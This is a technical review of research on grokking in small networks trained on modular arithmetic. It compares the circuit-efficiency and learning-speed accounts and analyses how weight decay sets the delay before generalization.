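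They do not derive how quickly the memorizing circuit's norm, P_M, grows with the number of training examples, D. In the simplest case, each stored example would have its own weights, all of about the same size. The squared norm would then grow in proportion to D, and P_M in proportion to √D, so four times as many examples would double P_M. Quadrupling the training set from the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient would therefore give the norms of 1 and 2 used in the simulation. Real networks probably store examples more economically. For instance, if the training set contains 30% of all pairs, a table that stores (a, b) and (b, a) as one entry needs about 15% fewer entries.

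With only a few training examples, a memorizing circuit that stores a short table should need less parameter norm than a generalizing circuit that computes rotations. If the norm needed for the table keeps rising as examples are added, the two circuits must need equal norm at some dataset size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Weight decay favours the generalizing circuit above this size and the memorizing circuit below it. Varma and colleagues add that a task with few possible inputs may never reach the critical size, even if the network trains on all of them.

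There is also a more general argument for why a rule should need less norm than a table. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks whose weights can take only values a fixed step δ apart, up to some maximum. For these networks, the smallest squared norm that can compute f approaches

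min ‖θ‖² ≈ δ² · K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. The proof works in both directions. Every non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, so a network with a small norm has few non-zero weights, and a short program can list them and run the network. In the other direction, a network can store a program in the pattern of which weights are zero and which are not, and then execute it.

A table of 3,830 random answers, each with 113 possible values, takes about 26,000 bits to store, and each extra example adds about 7 bits. A program for addition modulo 113 is very short, and its length does not depend on the number of examples. The norm needed to memorize the answers should therefore grow with the number of examples, while the norm needed to compute the rule should stay fixed, as in the argument from dataset size.

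The theorem applies to networks that repeat the same layers in a loop with unlimited memory, and only in the limit of very complex functions. It doesn't cover the networks in the grokking experiments, because the one-layer transformer makes a single pass and modular addition is a simple function. Musat also notes that the result describes the best possible weights, not how training reaches them. The theorem supports the general direction of the efficiency argument but doesn't predict how large the difference in norm should be on modular addition.

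### What the theory assumes

The allocation theorem assumes that all circuits give identical logits on the training data, but real circuits don't. The rotation circuit gives some wrong answers much higher logits than others, while memorization could in principle lower the logit of only the highest-scoring wrong answer for a particular training pair. A little memorization might then reduce the loss enough to justify its norm, even when κ is above 2.

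The mislabelled examples used by Doshi and colleagues are an extreme case, because the generalizing circuit cannot reproduce a wrong label however strong it is. According to the theory, weight decay makes a network stop memorizing such labels once storing them adds more to the weight penalty than it removes from the training loss. Weight decay can't be the only cause, though, since dropout and batch normalization also made their networks ignore wrong labels, and with ample training data the networks corrected some of them without any explicit regularization.

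The theorem also treats each circuit as a separate object with its own strength, and adds up the squared norms. This is exact only if no two circuits share a weight. If one weight contains a contribution u from one circuit and v from another, its square is

(u + v)² = u² + v² + 2uv

and the theorem leaves out the last term. Over many weights these terms may largely cancel, but that is an additional assumption. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, both circuits have to use the same embedding, so some overlap seems likely. The small networks of Doshi and colleagues come closer to the ideal, with separate neurons for memorizing and generalizing. Even there, the researchers describe weight decay as turning memorizing neurons into generalizing ones, which is hard to picture as a transfer of strength between two fixed circuits.

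Varma and colleagues point out another condition, that there should be no circuits with efficiency and speed between those of the two groups. If there were many, each change would be small, and test accuracy should improve gradually instead of jumping.

Varma and colleagues also assumed the power law that links strength and norm. They took it from plain ReLU networks and did not show that circuits inside a transformer follow it. In plain ReLU networks, κ equals the number of weight layers, so even a network with one hidden layer has κ = 2, which is higher than the 1.2 used in the simulation. The theorem implies that networks with κ of 2 or more should end up with no memorizing circuit.

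When κ is above 2, training may also fail to reach the best solution, which is all the theorem describes. The penalty rises fastest for the first bit of strength, so weight decay can remove a generalizing circuit that is efficient but still very weak. With κ = 3 and norms of 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing circuit, shifting strength to the generalizing circuit starts to lower the penalty only once it has at least one sixty-fourth of the memorizing circuit's strength. A network that has settled on memorization could therefore stay there, even though a solution with a lower penalty exists. Whether it escapes would depend on how much of the generalizing circuit the random starting weights and early training had already produced.

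The theory does not explain why the generalizing circuit forms slowly. The simulation produces a delay by giving this circuit a small starting factor, but an efficient circuit could also form quickly. Varma and colleagues list this as an open question.

Other researchers object to the emphasis on norm. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained on modular arithmetic generalized without weight decay and ended with larger norms than they started with. A network can therefore grok without its norm falling. This result is compatible with the claim about efficiency, which compares the norms of two circuits at the same logit size. Without weight decay, a network can keep enlarging its logits, so its total norm can rise even if it is moving to a more efficient circuit.

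*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the possibility that a network first finds the general solution, which then allows its norm to shrink, rather than the smaller norm leading to the solution. This is partly consistent with the efficiency theory, in which the total norm falls because the network replaces one circuit with another that needs less norm. In that theory, the cause of the replacement is steady pressure from weight decay, which makes the lower-norm circuit the better solution.

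## Tests with more and less training data

If every extra example makes a table of stored answers more expensive and leaves the cost of a rule unchanged, the balance between the two circuits should depend on the size of the training set. Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer:

- To produce logits of a given size, a memorizing circuit needs more norm as the number of examples D grows, while a generalizing circuit needs the same norm at any D.
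- A grokked network loses the rule if it goes on training on a small enough part of the data, and the loss sets in sharply around the critical dataset size.
- The test accuracy it ends up with does not depend on the strength of weight decay.
- Near the critical size, some networks generalize late and only partly.

They knew of no earlier report of a network losing the rule in this way or generalizing late and only partly, so predicting these results was a harder test of the theory than explaining familiar curves.

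### The norm each circuit needs

In an ordinary run both circuits share one set of weights, so the norm of each can't be measured directly. Varma and colleagues therefore trained networks that contain only one of the circuits. For pure memorization, they gave the training pairs random labels. Because random labels have no rule to find, the researchers took the network's whole norm as the norm needed to memorize. For pure generalization, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logit vector came from the patterns that rotation produces.

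The researchers trained networks with different random seeds and dataset sizes (D), varying λ to get networks with different parameter norms. For each run, they recorded the correct logit, the parameter norm of the whole network, and D. They then sorted the runs into six bands by logit size and plotted norm against D within each band. As predicted, the norm rose with D in memorizing networks and stayed flat in generalizing networks.

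This is the best direct support for the efficiency idea, because the researchers set the norms by hand in the simulation with two lookup tables. The evidence is weaker near the critical size because the purely generalizing networks came from large training sets, so their flat norm line has to be extended down to the sizes where it should meet the line for memorizing networks. Random labels may also exaggerate the norm needed to memorize, because a network can store (a, b) and (b, a) as one entry only when the labels are true.

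The results also varied a lot between seeds. The memorizing networks had a much wider range of norms than the generalizing ones, and at the extremes some were more efficient than generalizing networks. Among the generalizing networks, the link between larger norms and larger logits appeared only when the researchers compared runs with the same seed and dataset size but different λ. They suspect that the random starting weights determine which version of a circuit a network learns, such as which key frequencies it uses, and that some versions are more efficient than others. If so, the critical dataset size differs from run to run.

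### Retraining a grokked network on less data

If the table needs a larger parameter norm as examples are added, it should need a smaller one as they are removed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on a small subset. They call the resulting loss of the rule ungrokking. In one set of 70 runs, with seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs and ten seeds each, training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy also started at 100%, but it collapsed on the smallest subsets and settled at intermediate values on some mid-sized ones.

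Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In ungrokking, the network is given no new examples and already answers all the remaining ones correctly, so the training loss alone would change it little. According to the efficiency theory, weight decay causes the change, because memorizing a few hundred examples takes less parameter norm than computing the answers with rotations.

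The third and least obvious prediction is that changing the strength of weight decay, λ, should not move the threshold. According to the theory, λ sets the total strength of the circuits but not how they share it. When the researchers plotted final test accuracy against subset size for several values of λ, the curves were almost identical. They repeated the experiment on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, with 100,000 steps of retraining. Test accuracy often fell to nearly zero, and on most tasks the threshold did not change with λ.

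The prediction covers only a network's final state, and λ can still affect whether the network reaches it. For example, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes a network of 12,000 parameters trained on 80% of the table for addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% at λ = 0.1 and in none at λ = 1. At λ = 1 its best accuracy on unseen pairs averaged 2%, so weight decay had probably stopped it from learning at all.

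Networks can also lose a rule for other reasons. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalized and then failed again after about ten million steps, on their original dataset and with λ = 0. The efficiency theory doesn't predict this collapse, since it assumes weight decay and no data was removed. A fall in test accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that circuit efficiency is the cause. The retraining experiments are evidence for efficiency because the fall depends on the size of the subset and hardly at all on λ.

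### Networks that generalize halfway

When the two circuits are equally efficient, the theory allows either one circuit to have all the strength or both to share it, depending on the degree κ. Only sharing would produce partial test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking when it appears long after the network has fitted the training data, so the theory could still have been right if they had not observed semi-grokking.

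Semi-grokking, a delayed rise to only partial test accuracy, is hard to observe. The time to grok grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, the critical size at which the memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient varies between seeds, and test accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits. The researchers therefore trained 200 networks from scratch, ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. They hoped that in some runs an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one would make the two circuits about equally efficient.

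At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and in one example test accuracy finished at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or climbed in several steps, before generalizing fully. One hand-picked run on 1,532 pairs, 12% of the table, shows how slow this can be:

| Epoch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 million | Test accuracy rose to about 55% and stayed there |
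| 18 million | The parameter norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100% |
| 32 million | Test loss rose again, for reasons the researchers don't know |

The main run by Nanda and colleagues, on two and a half times as many pairs, had finished cleanup by epoch 14,000.

Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. They also guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalized fully with more training. The six cases are therefore weaker evidence for a stable mixture of the two circuits.

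### Two estimates of the critical size

Comparing these two experiments shows the clearest problem for the theory. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached a test accuracy of about 70%, while grokked networks that continued training on a subset ended at the same accuracy with only about 800 to 1,000. If the critical dataset size depended only on which circuit is more efficient, the two numbers should be close. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

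In another check on small datasets, networks that started from grokked weights always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The networks trained from scratch had therefore not found the best available solution. The figure of 2,000 probably reflects how hard the generalizing circuit is to find as well as how much norm it needs, which suggests that the other estimate is closer to the real balance.

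In the networks that started from grokked weights, the ratio of the generalizing circuit's correct logit to the memorizing circuit's rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. These runs fit the theory well, but they test only networks that already contain the rule. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, the outcome seems to depend on the network's starting weights.

The amount of data needed to generalize also depends on model size. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* repeated the from-scratch experiment with one-layer transformers of different widths. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol. With 11 seeds per setting, networks of width 64 reached near-perfect test accuracy with 3,000 pairs, and networks of width 32 needed 4,000. Varma and colleagues used networks of width 128, and some of these networks generalized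 with fewer than 2,000 pairs, which fits the trend. *Unified View* also found semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 pairs at every width, but its main results are averages over seeds, so an average of 50% could come from 11 half-successful runs or from a mixture of successes and failures.

A very narrow network, of width 8, could not memorize all 3,000 of its training pairs. It memorized some, then began to generalize, and its training and test accuracy improved together. Its parameter norm rose during this change, whereas the norm fell in the networks that grokked. This makes sense if the training loss drove the change, because a network that can't store every answer must learn the rule to fit its data, with or without weight decay. The study uses "ungrokking" for networks that memorize and never generalize, so it does not repeat the retraining experiment.

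The efficiency theory does not predict how width affects the critical size. The effect depends on how much norm each circuit needs in a wider network, which the study did not measure. The trend may not hold elsewhere. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports the opposite in language models, where larger models needed more data before they began to generalize.

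### Memorization and generalization as a race

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied model size in terms of learning speed instead of parameter norm. They suggested that a network groks when it can memorize its training data faster than it can learn the rule. If it learns the rule faster, its test accuracy rises along with its training accuracy.

They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the table for division modulo a prime p, with λ = 1. They measured generalization time as the number of epochs a network took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs. To measure memorization time, they trained a network of the same size on the same number of random examples and counted the epochs until it reached 99% accuracy on them.

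To compare datasets and models of different sizes, they measured both in bits. A random label with V possible values takes log₂V bits to store, so n labels take n · log₂V bits. Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. With P parameters, the labels therefore fill this fraction of the network's capacity:

f = n · log₂V / (0.785 · P)

Across all the datasets and model sizes, the memorization time depended almost entirely on f and grew exponentially with it:

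T_mem ≈ 12.1 · e^(11.1 f) epochs

A network takes about 37 epochs to memorize labels that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 epochs to memorize labels that fill half of it. The formula is a fit to measurements with this fraction, f, between 0.02 and 0.51. A second fit on a different range gave an exponent of 15.5 instead of 11.1.

As a possible reason for the exponential form, Song and Ye propose interference between examples. An update that helps the network learn one new example disturbs the examples it has already stored, because they share weights. Suppose that protecting each stored example blocks the update in c out of P possible directions, chosen at random. After n examples, the surviving share of the squared length of the update is on average

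(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P)

so the last few examples take exponentially longer to learn as the network fills up. The researchers have not measured c in a real network and present this only as a candidate explanation.

Small networks could generalize without delay even when they had more than enough capacity to memorize their training data. One network for division modulo 107 had about 137,000 parameters, enough to store nearly three times the information in its training labels, yet it learned the rule with no delay in at least one of ten runs. Grokking therefore requires a network to memorize quickly, in addition to having the capacity to memorize.

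Song and Ye compared the model size at which the two times are equal with the smallest size that showed a delay in all ten seeds, which they call consistent grokking. The two sizes rose together over ten primes from 97 to 139 (rank correlation 0.99), but the size predicted from the two times was typically 48% too high. They acknowledge that the test is not fully independent, because the generalization time and the delay come from the same accuracy curves. The random examples had random inputs as well as random labels, so they may be harder or easier to store than real pairs from the table.

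### The prime beyond which nothing groks

The generalization time fell with model size P roughly as 1/P^1.1. The memorization time fell much more steeply at first and then levelled off, since even a network with plenty of spare capacity needs some time to learn its examples. According to these fitted curves, memorization is faster than generalization only in a middle range of model sizes. Smaller networks memorize more slowly because they have limited capacity, and very large ones learn the rule before they memorize the examples.

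A larger prime means more pairs to memorize, which narrows this range. The fits predict that the range disappears at p ≈ 168 (uncertainty interval 149 to 193), so no model of any size should grok consistently above that value.

Song and Ye fitted the curves only on primes up to 139 and then tested larger ones. Consistent grokking became rarer but still occurred in five cases beyond the predicted limit of 168, three at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191. It occurred at none of the model sizes they tried for 193, 197 and 199, although single runs at these primes often showed a delay. At p = 197, one model size had a delay in eight of ten seeds. The predicted limit is therefore a rough trend, and it depends on requiring every seed to grok at a given model size. The fits also imply that very large networks stop grokking, but the experiments did not confirm this.

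Many of these delays are very short. At p = 197 they lasted 1 to 6 epochs of about 38 updates each, while the run by Nanda and colleagues took thousands of updates to go from memorizing to generalizing. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table and Song and Ye on half. When Song and Ye trained on 40%, 30% or 25% of the table at p = 197, consistent grokking returned at about 760,000, 210,000 and 110,000 parameters, respectively. The race explains this, because a network with fewer examples memorizes them faster and so can finish before it learns the rule.

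### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts start from the same idea, that memorizing gets harder with every example and the rule does not. Both also measure memorization on random labels. They differ in what they count as the cost, which is norm for Varma and colleagues and training time for Song and Ye. As a result, they answer different questions:

| Situation | Circuit efficiency | Competing speeds |
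|---|---|---|
| Very few examples | The network keeps memorizing, however long it trains | Memorization comes first, and nothing follows about the end state |
| Very many examples | The network generalizes, with a delay only if the rule forms slowly | The rule comes first, so there is no delay |
| A grokked network retrained on a small subset | It loses the rule | No prediction |
| A larger model on the same data | No prediction without knowing each circuit's norm | Faster memorization, so a delay can appear |
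| Stronger weight decay | The critical size stays the same | Both times can change, and so can the size at which grokking begins |

The accounts are mostly compatible. The efficiency theory assumes that the generalizing circuit forms more slowly than the memorizing one, and Song and Ye measured when that is true. Together they limit grokking to an intermediate range of training set sizes. With too few examples the network never gets past memorization, and with too many it learns the rule before it has memorized much.

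The efficiency theory explains ungrokking, but learning speed alone does not. A grokked network already has the rule and already fits the small subset, so learning speed gives no reason for it to switch back to memorizing. However, speed does explain why a small network with room to memorize would generalize at once, which efficiency does not.

The two studies come closest to direct disagreement on weight decay, but their experiments measured different things. Varma and colleagues found that λ did not change the dataset size at which a grokked network loses the rule. Song and Ye found that λ changed the gap between their predicted and observed model sizes, so their method needs recalibrating for each setting. They could locate both sizes in only 19 of 42 combinations of prime and λ. Both results can be right, because a network can end in the same state at any λ but take a different time to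 get there.

### Grokking with too little data

*When Data Falls Short* reports grokking on datasets that should be too small for it. The researchers used knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from both the correct answers and the output probabilities of a trained teacher network. The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had grokked modulo 113 on 35% of the pairs. The student had to learn addition or subtraction modulo 107.

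Without a teacher, networks trained on 25% or less of the pairs modulo 107 did not grok. At 20%, they had not generalized after 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. With the teacher, students generalized quickly at both 25% and 20%, even without weight decay, although weight decay improved the result.

The teacher can't simply have passed on the answers, because the sum modulo 113 differs from the sum modulo 107 for about half of all pairs. The researchers also took the teacher's probabilities from the position of the operator symbol rather than the final position, where the network gives its answer. They wanted the student to learn a general representation of the operation that did not depend on the modulus.

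The paper treats 25% of the table as the critical size and concludes that distillation makes grokking possible below it. But 20% of the table modulo 107 is about 2,290 pairs. Varma and colleagues used a similar network and a slightly larger prime, and some of their networks trained from scratch generalized on fewer pairs after millions of epochs. Their grokked networks kept much of their test accuracy when training continued on about 1,000 pairs. The 25% threshold is probably the point below which grokking takes longer than 30,000 steps, not the point at which memorizing becomes more efficient. If so, distillation helped the students find the generalizing circuit sooner, and the result provides little evidence about which circuit needs less norm.

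In the paper's most demanding test of the critical size, a network that had grokked modulo 113 then learned modulo 107 with a teacher. It did well even with 10% of the data, or about 1,150 pairs. That is fewer than the 2,000 estimated for training from scratch but slightly more than the 800 to 1,000 estimated from retraining. Like the retrained networks, this one started with a working rule.

Even a clear success on fewer pairs might not contradict the efficiency theory, because distillation changes the task. A memorizing student has to store a set of probabilities for each example instead of a single answer, which should require a larger parameter norm. If a generalizing student can reproduce the same probabilities with a smaller norm, the critical size should fall. Researchers could test this by measuring the norm of both kinds of student, as Varma and colleagues did for networks trained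 on ordinary labels.

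## How long the removal takes

With enough data, a network needs less parameter norm to implement the rule than to store the answers, but one that has already memorized its training pairs is slow to switch to the rule. In the run by Nanda and colleagues, more than 12,000 steps passed between the end of memorization and the end of cleanup. The learning rate η and the weight decay coefficient λ set a natural unit for such delays.

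### The pace of weight decay

Once a network has memorized its training pairs, the loss gradient almost vanishes, but AdamW goes on multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. If nothing opposes this, the parameter norm after t steps is

‖θ_t‖ = (1 − ηλ)^t ‖θ_0‖ ≈ e^(−ηλt) ‖θ_0‖

The natural unit of time is therefore 1/(ηλ) steps. The norm halves every ln 2/(ηλ) steps, which is about 693 steps for η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and about 6,930 steps for λ = 0.1. To fall from a norm N₁ to a norm N₂ takes

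T = ln(N₁/N₂) / (ηλ) steps

The delay grows with the logarithm of the starting norm, so the starting norm affects it much less than λ does. At λ = 1, a starting norm ten times larger adds about 2,300 steps, while a λ ten times smaller makes the whole delay ten times longer.

These figures apply to weights that don't help fit the training data. Weight decay can't shrink the other weights as freely, because the training loss would rise and its gradient would restore them.

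### A fast phase and a slow drift

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, worked out how the two forces combine. They studied gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ

Training provably splits into two phases when the weight decay coefficient λ is very small. In the first phase, weight decay has little effect, and the network reaches the same point it would have reached without it, where the loss gradient is zero. Such points usually form a connected set, because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. In the second phase, the network drifts along this set towards a smaller norm. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and the loss gradient cancels the part of this pull that would raise the training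 loss, leaving only the part that points along the set. The drift takes a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps at learning rate η.

Both phases occur in a model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly. If the weights start at (5, −1), the loss gradient changes both by the same amount and quickly brings them to (4, −2). After that, the loss gradient holds their sum near 2 despite a small weight decay. The difference between the weights, initially 6, doesn't affect the training loss, so weight decay shrinks it by the fraction ηλ per step. The weights drift to about (1, 1), and their norm falls from 4.5 to 1.4. The model's output for the unseen input (1, 0) falls from 4 to 1, while its output for the training example stays near 2.

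Whether this change improves the model depends on the true rule. If the true weights are (1, 1), the drift looks like grokking, but if they are (4, −2), it makes a correct model wrong. Boursier and colleagues say that their theorem describes only the path of the weights and doesn't imply that test loss improves.

One test of the two-phase picture used a task where a small norm should help, filling in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The table was a combination of only three patterns, but the model could use ten. It quickly fitted the known entries using all ten, but its norm was large and it predicted the missing entries poorly. Around time 100, seven of the patterns began to fade, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the true table. With λ = 0.001, the time 1/λ is 1,000, which is the right order of magnitude for the removal.

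The theorem does not cover the standard grokking experiments. It assumes a smooth loss and weights that stay bounded without weight decay. With cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly, the weights can instead grow forever, so Boursier and colleagues leave classification as an open problem. The theorem also describes gradient flow, which does not rescale gradients as AdamW does.

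### Large starting weights

By the norm formula, starting with larger weights should lengthen the delay. Liu and colleagues lengthened it this way in *Omnigrok*. In their picture, test loss is lowest in a shell at distance w_c from the origin, which they call the "Goldilocks zone". A network that starts far outside the shell quickly finds weights that fit only the training data. Weight decay then brings it inwards, and it reaches the shell after about ln(‖θ_0‖/w_c)/(ηλ) steps, in the notation above. A network that starts near the shell should generalize without a delay.

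The researchers could therefore produce grokking on tasks that don't normally show it, such as recognizing handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and judging whether film reviews were positive (IMDB). They did this by combining large starting weights with small training sets and weight decay. These experiments show that grokking can occur outside arithmetic. They provide little evidence about how often it occurs in ordinary training, because the researchers chose the settings to cause it.

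In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) objected that the zone itself needs explaining. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the size of the logits but not which one is largest. Any set of predictions possible at one norm is therefore possible at every other norm, so the norm alone can't determine whether a network generalizes. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) treats the norm as a measure of how long a description the model needs, which makes the zone a region of low complexity. That restates the idea in more general terms but doesn't answer the objection, since a rescaled network makes the same predictions.

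Lyu and colleagues looked at how the direction of the weights changes during training. They started a network at α times a fixed set of weights, with α large and λ small. At first the weights mostly shrink without turning:

θ(t) ≈ α e^(−λt) θ_start

While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction changes the outputs a lot, so the network can fit the training data and keep its internal features almost exactly as they were at the random start. It behaves like a linear model built on those fixed features, which researchers call the kernel regime. Such a model can memorize but often generalizes badly. After a time of about

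ln α / λ

the factor αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1. Small turns are no longer enough to fit the data, and the network has to change its features. Lyu and colleagues proved that the network is still in the kernel regime slightly before this time, at (1 − c) ln α/λ for any small c, and has left it by (1 + c) ln α/λ, when it is moving towards a solution with a large margin for its norm. The changeover therefore takes up a small part of the total delay, which would explain why test accuracy jumps instead of climbing steadily.

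The proof applies to gradient flow on simplified models. The network must be smooth, its outputs must scale as a fixed power of its weights and be zero at initialization, and the main classification result covers only two classes. The experiments are closer to the usual setting. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, using plain gradient descent. They set η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, so 1/(ηλ) is 5 million steps. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after roughly 10 million, or about two units of 1/(ηλ). A larger α or a smaller λ delayed the jump, as the theory predicts.

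They also constructed the opposite case, using data that a simple linear classifier on all the inputs separates by a wide margin. The early kernel solution generalizes well here, so the network starts with perfect test accuracy, then suddenly loses much of it as weight decay moves it to another solution. They call this misgrokking. It confirms what the two-weight model showed, that the drift always reduces the norm but leads to generalization only when the low-norm solution is the right one.

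### Measured delays

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues turned the timescale into a formula for the delay:

T_grok − T_mem ≈ (1/γ) · ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training and test accuracy pass 99%, θ_mem and θ_post are the weights at memorization and after grokking, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step. They derived upper and lower bounds of this form for plain gradient descent, assuming that the network is nearly linear in its weights and that the loss gradient is exactly zero wherever the network fits the training data. For the real transformers they trained with AdamW, the formula is only an empirical fit.

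They give γ, the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks per step, as ηλ for plain gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW. But if weight decay shrinks the norm by the fraction ηλ per step, it shrinks the squared norm by about 2ηλ. The factor of two doesn't matter for a bound that ignores constants, but it matters for predicting a number of steps and for interpreting one of their results. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1 they measured γ = 0.0014 and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by about 40%. Weight decay alone would give 0.002, so the norm fell more slowly than that, probably because the loss gradient was still restoring some of the weights.

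The main test varied λ from 0.001 to 5 on addition modulo 97, using a one-layer transformer trained on half the addition table, with ten seeds per value. The table below gives the norm of the whole network (the square root of the published averages). Truong and colleagues published each delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm in their formula. That adjustment has been reversed here to give the measured delays. The last column is the time that unopposed decay would need for the same fall in norm, ln(N₁/N₂)/(ηλ).

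| λ | Runs that grokked | Norm at memorization | Norm at the end | Measured delay (steps) | Unopposed decay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | 122 | 123 | none in 15,000 | |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 121 | 109 | none in 15,000 | |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 116 | 44 | about 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 101 | 31 | about 4,200 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 79 | 24 | about 2,100 | 2,400 |
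| 1 | 10 of 10 | 51 | 16 | about 1,000 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 24 | 25 | | |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | | 15 | | |

For λ between 0.1 and 1, the simple formula is within about 25% of the measured delay. But it needs the norm after grokking as an input, so the agreement shows that the norm fell at about the rate set by weight decay, but not why test accuracy rose at that norm.

The total time to grok was 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1 and 2,100 at λ = 1, about a sixfold difference for a tenfold change in λ. Truong and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a smaller norm ratio under stronger weight decay, but in their data the norm ratio is slightly larger at λ = 1. A simpler explanation is that the total includes the time needed to memorize, about 600 steps at λ = 0.1 and 1,100 at λ = 1. Excluding that time, the delay is about twelve times longer at the smaller λ.

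Networks failed to grok at the lowest and highest weight decay for different reasons. At λ = 0.01, unopposed decay would need almost 100,000 steps to shrink the norm as much as it shrank at λ = 0.1, but the runs stopped at 15,000. These networks might well have grokked with more training. At λ = 5, the weight decay was too strong for the networks to grok. At λ = 2, three runs grokked after an average of about 44,000 steps, and their norm was almost the same at memorization and at the end. The formula can't account for these three runs.

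The formula was also less accurate when the researchers changed other settings. With λ = 1, they lowered η 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, and the average time to grok rose about 120-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000. Truong and colleagues count this as support for a delay proportional to 1/η, and suggest that the norm ratio may also change with η. For this to explain the whole discrepancy, the logarithm of the ratio would have to grow sixfold, which means that the norm would fall by a factor of about 1,000 during grokking instead of about 3.

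On multiplication modulo 97, the measured delay was 3,320 steps, while unopposed decay would take about 1,600. The delays at the three smaller primes were also more than twice as long as unopposed decay would take. On addition modulo 97, the delay was about 950 steps. A larger norm ratio explains little of the difference between multiplication and addition, because the logarithm of the ratio was only a fifth larger for multiplication.

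On a third task, a version of the three-position problem that Merrill and colleagues used, the network generalized as soon as it fitted the training data, or slightly earlier. Its norm was larger at the end of training than at memorization, which fits the claim that delayed generalization of this kind requires the norm to fall.

The researchers also tried to predict the delay by fitting a curve to the norm over the first 100 steps after memorization. Over 60 seeds at one setting, the prediction was off by 35% on average and almost always too long. The delays varied by only about 19% between seeds, so guessing the average delay would have been more accurate. A fair test of the method would use settings where nobody had already measured the delay.

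### The effect of momentum

The timescale also depends on how the training algorithm applies weight decay. Momentum carries a fraction β of each step into the next one. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, compared the two forms of weight decay for gradient descent with momentum. If weight decay is an L2 penalty in the loss, its pull goes into the momentum too, and a pull at one step is repeated at strength β, β² and so on at the following steps. These add up to

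1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β)

so the total pull is ten times stronger at β = 0.9. With decoupled weight decay, each pull acts only once. For weights that the loss gradient no longer affects, the two timescales are

L2 penalty: (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps, decoupled: 1/(ηλ) steps

*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* notes that momentum breaks the equivalence between the L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay. In a linear model with η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, the part of the weights that the training data did not constrain halved in about 332 steps under the L2 penalty and about 6,930 under decoupled weight decay. The timescale above gives 347 steps rather than 332 for the L2 penalty because it is an approximation for weak weight decay. Kim's exact rate agrees with the measurement to several decimal places.

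Kim also separated the weight changes that matter for generalization from those that don't. In the two-weight model, the difference between the weights had no effect on the training example but changed the answer for the input (1, 0). A larger model also has directions in its weights that change no answer on any input. Weight decay shrinks the weights equally fast in both kinds of direction, but only the first kind affects test loss. After the linear model had fitted its training data, Kim checked this by enlarging only the part of the weights that affects unseen inputs. The training predictions didn't change, and a tenfold enlargement delayed generalization by about 1,100 steps, which matches the delay calculated from the exact rate.

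The proof covers models that are linear in their weights and use squared error, and the experiments on the linear model only confirm the algebra. To test whether the timescale holds in a nonlinear network, Kim trained a small two-layer network on 158 of the 289 pairs for addition modulo 17, with starting weights five times the usual size and an L2 penalty. At η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9, the unit (1 − β)/(ηλ) is about 1,700 steps. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 400 steps, and test accuracy passed 90% after about 10,500, or six units.

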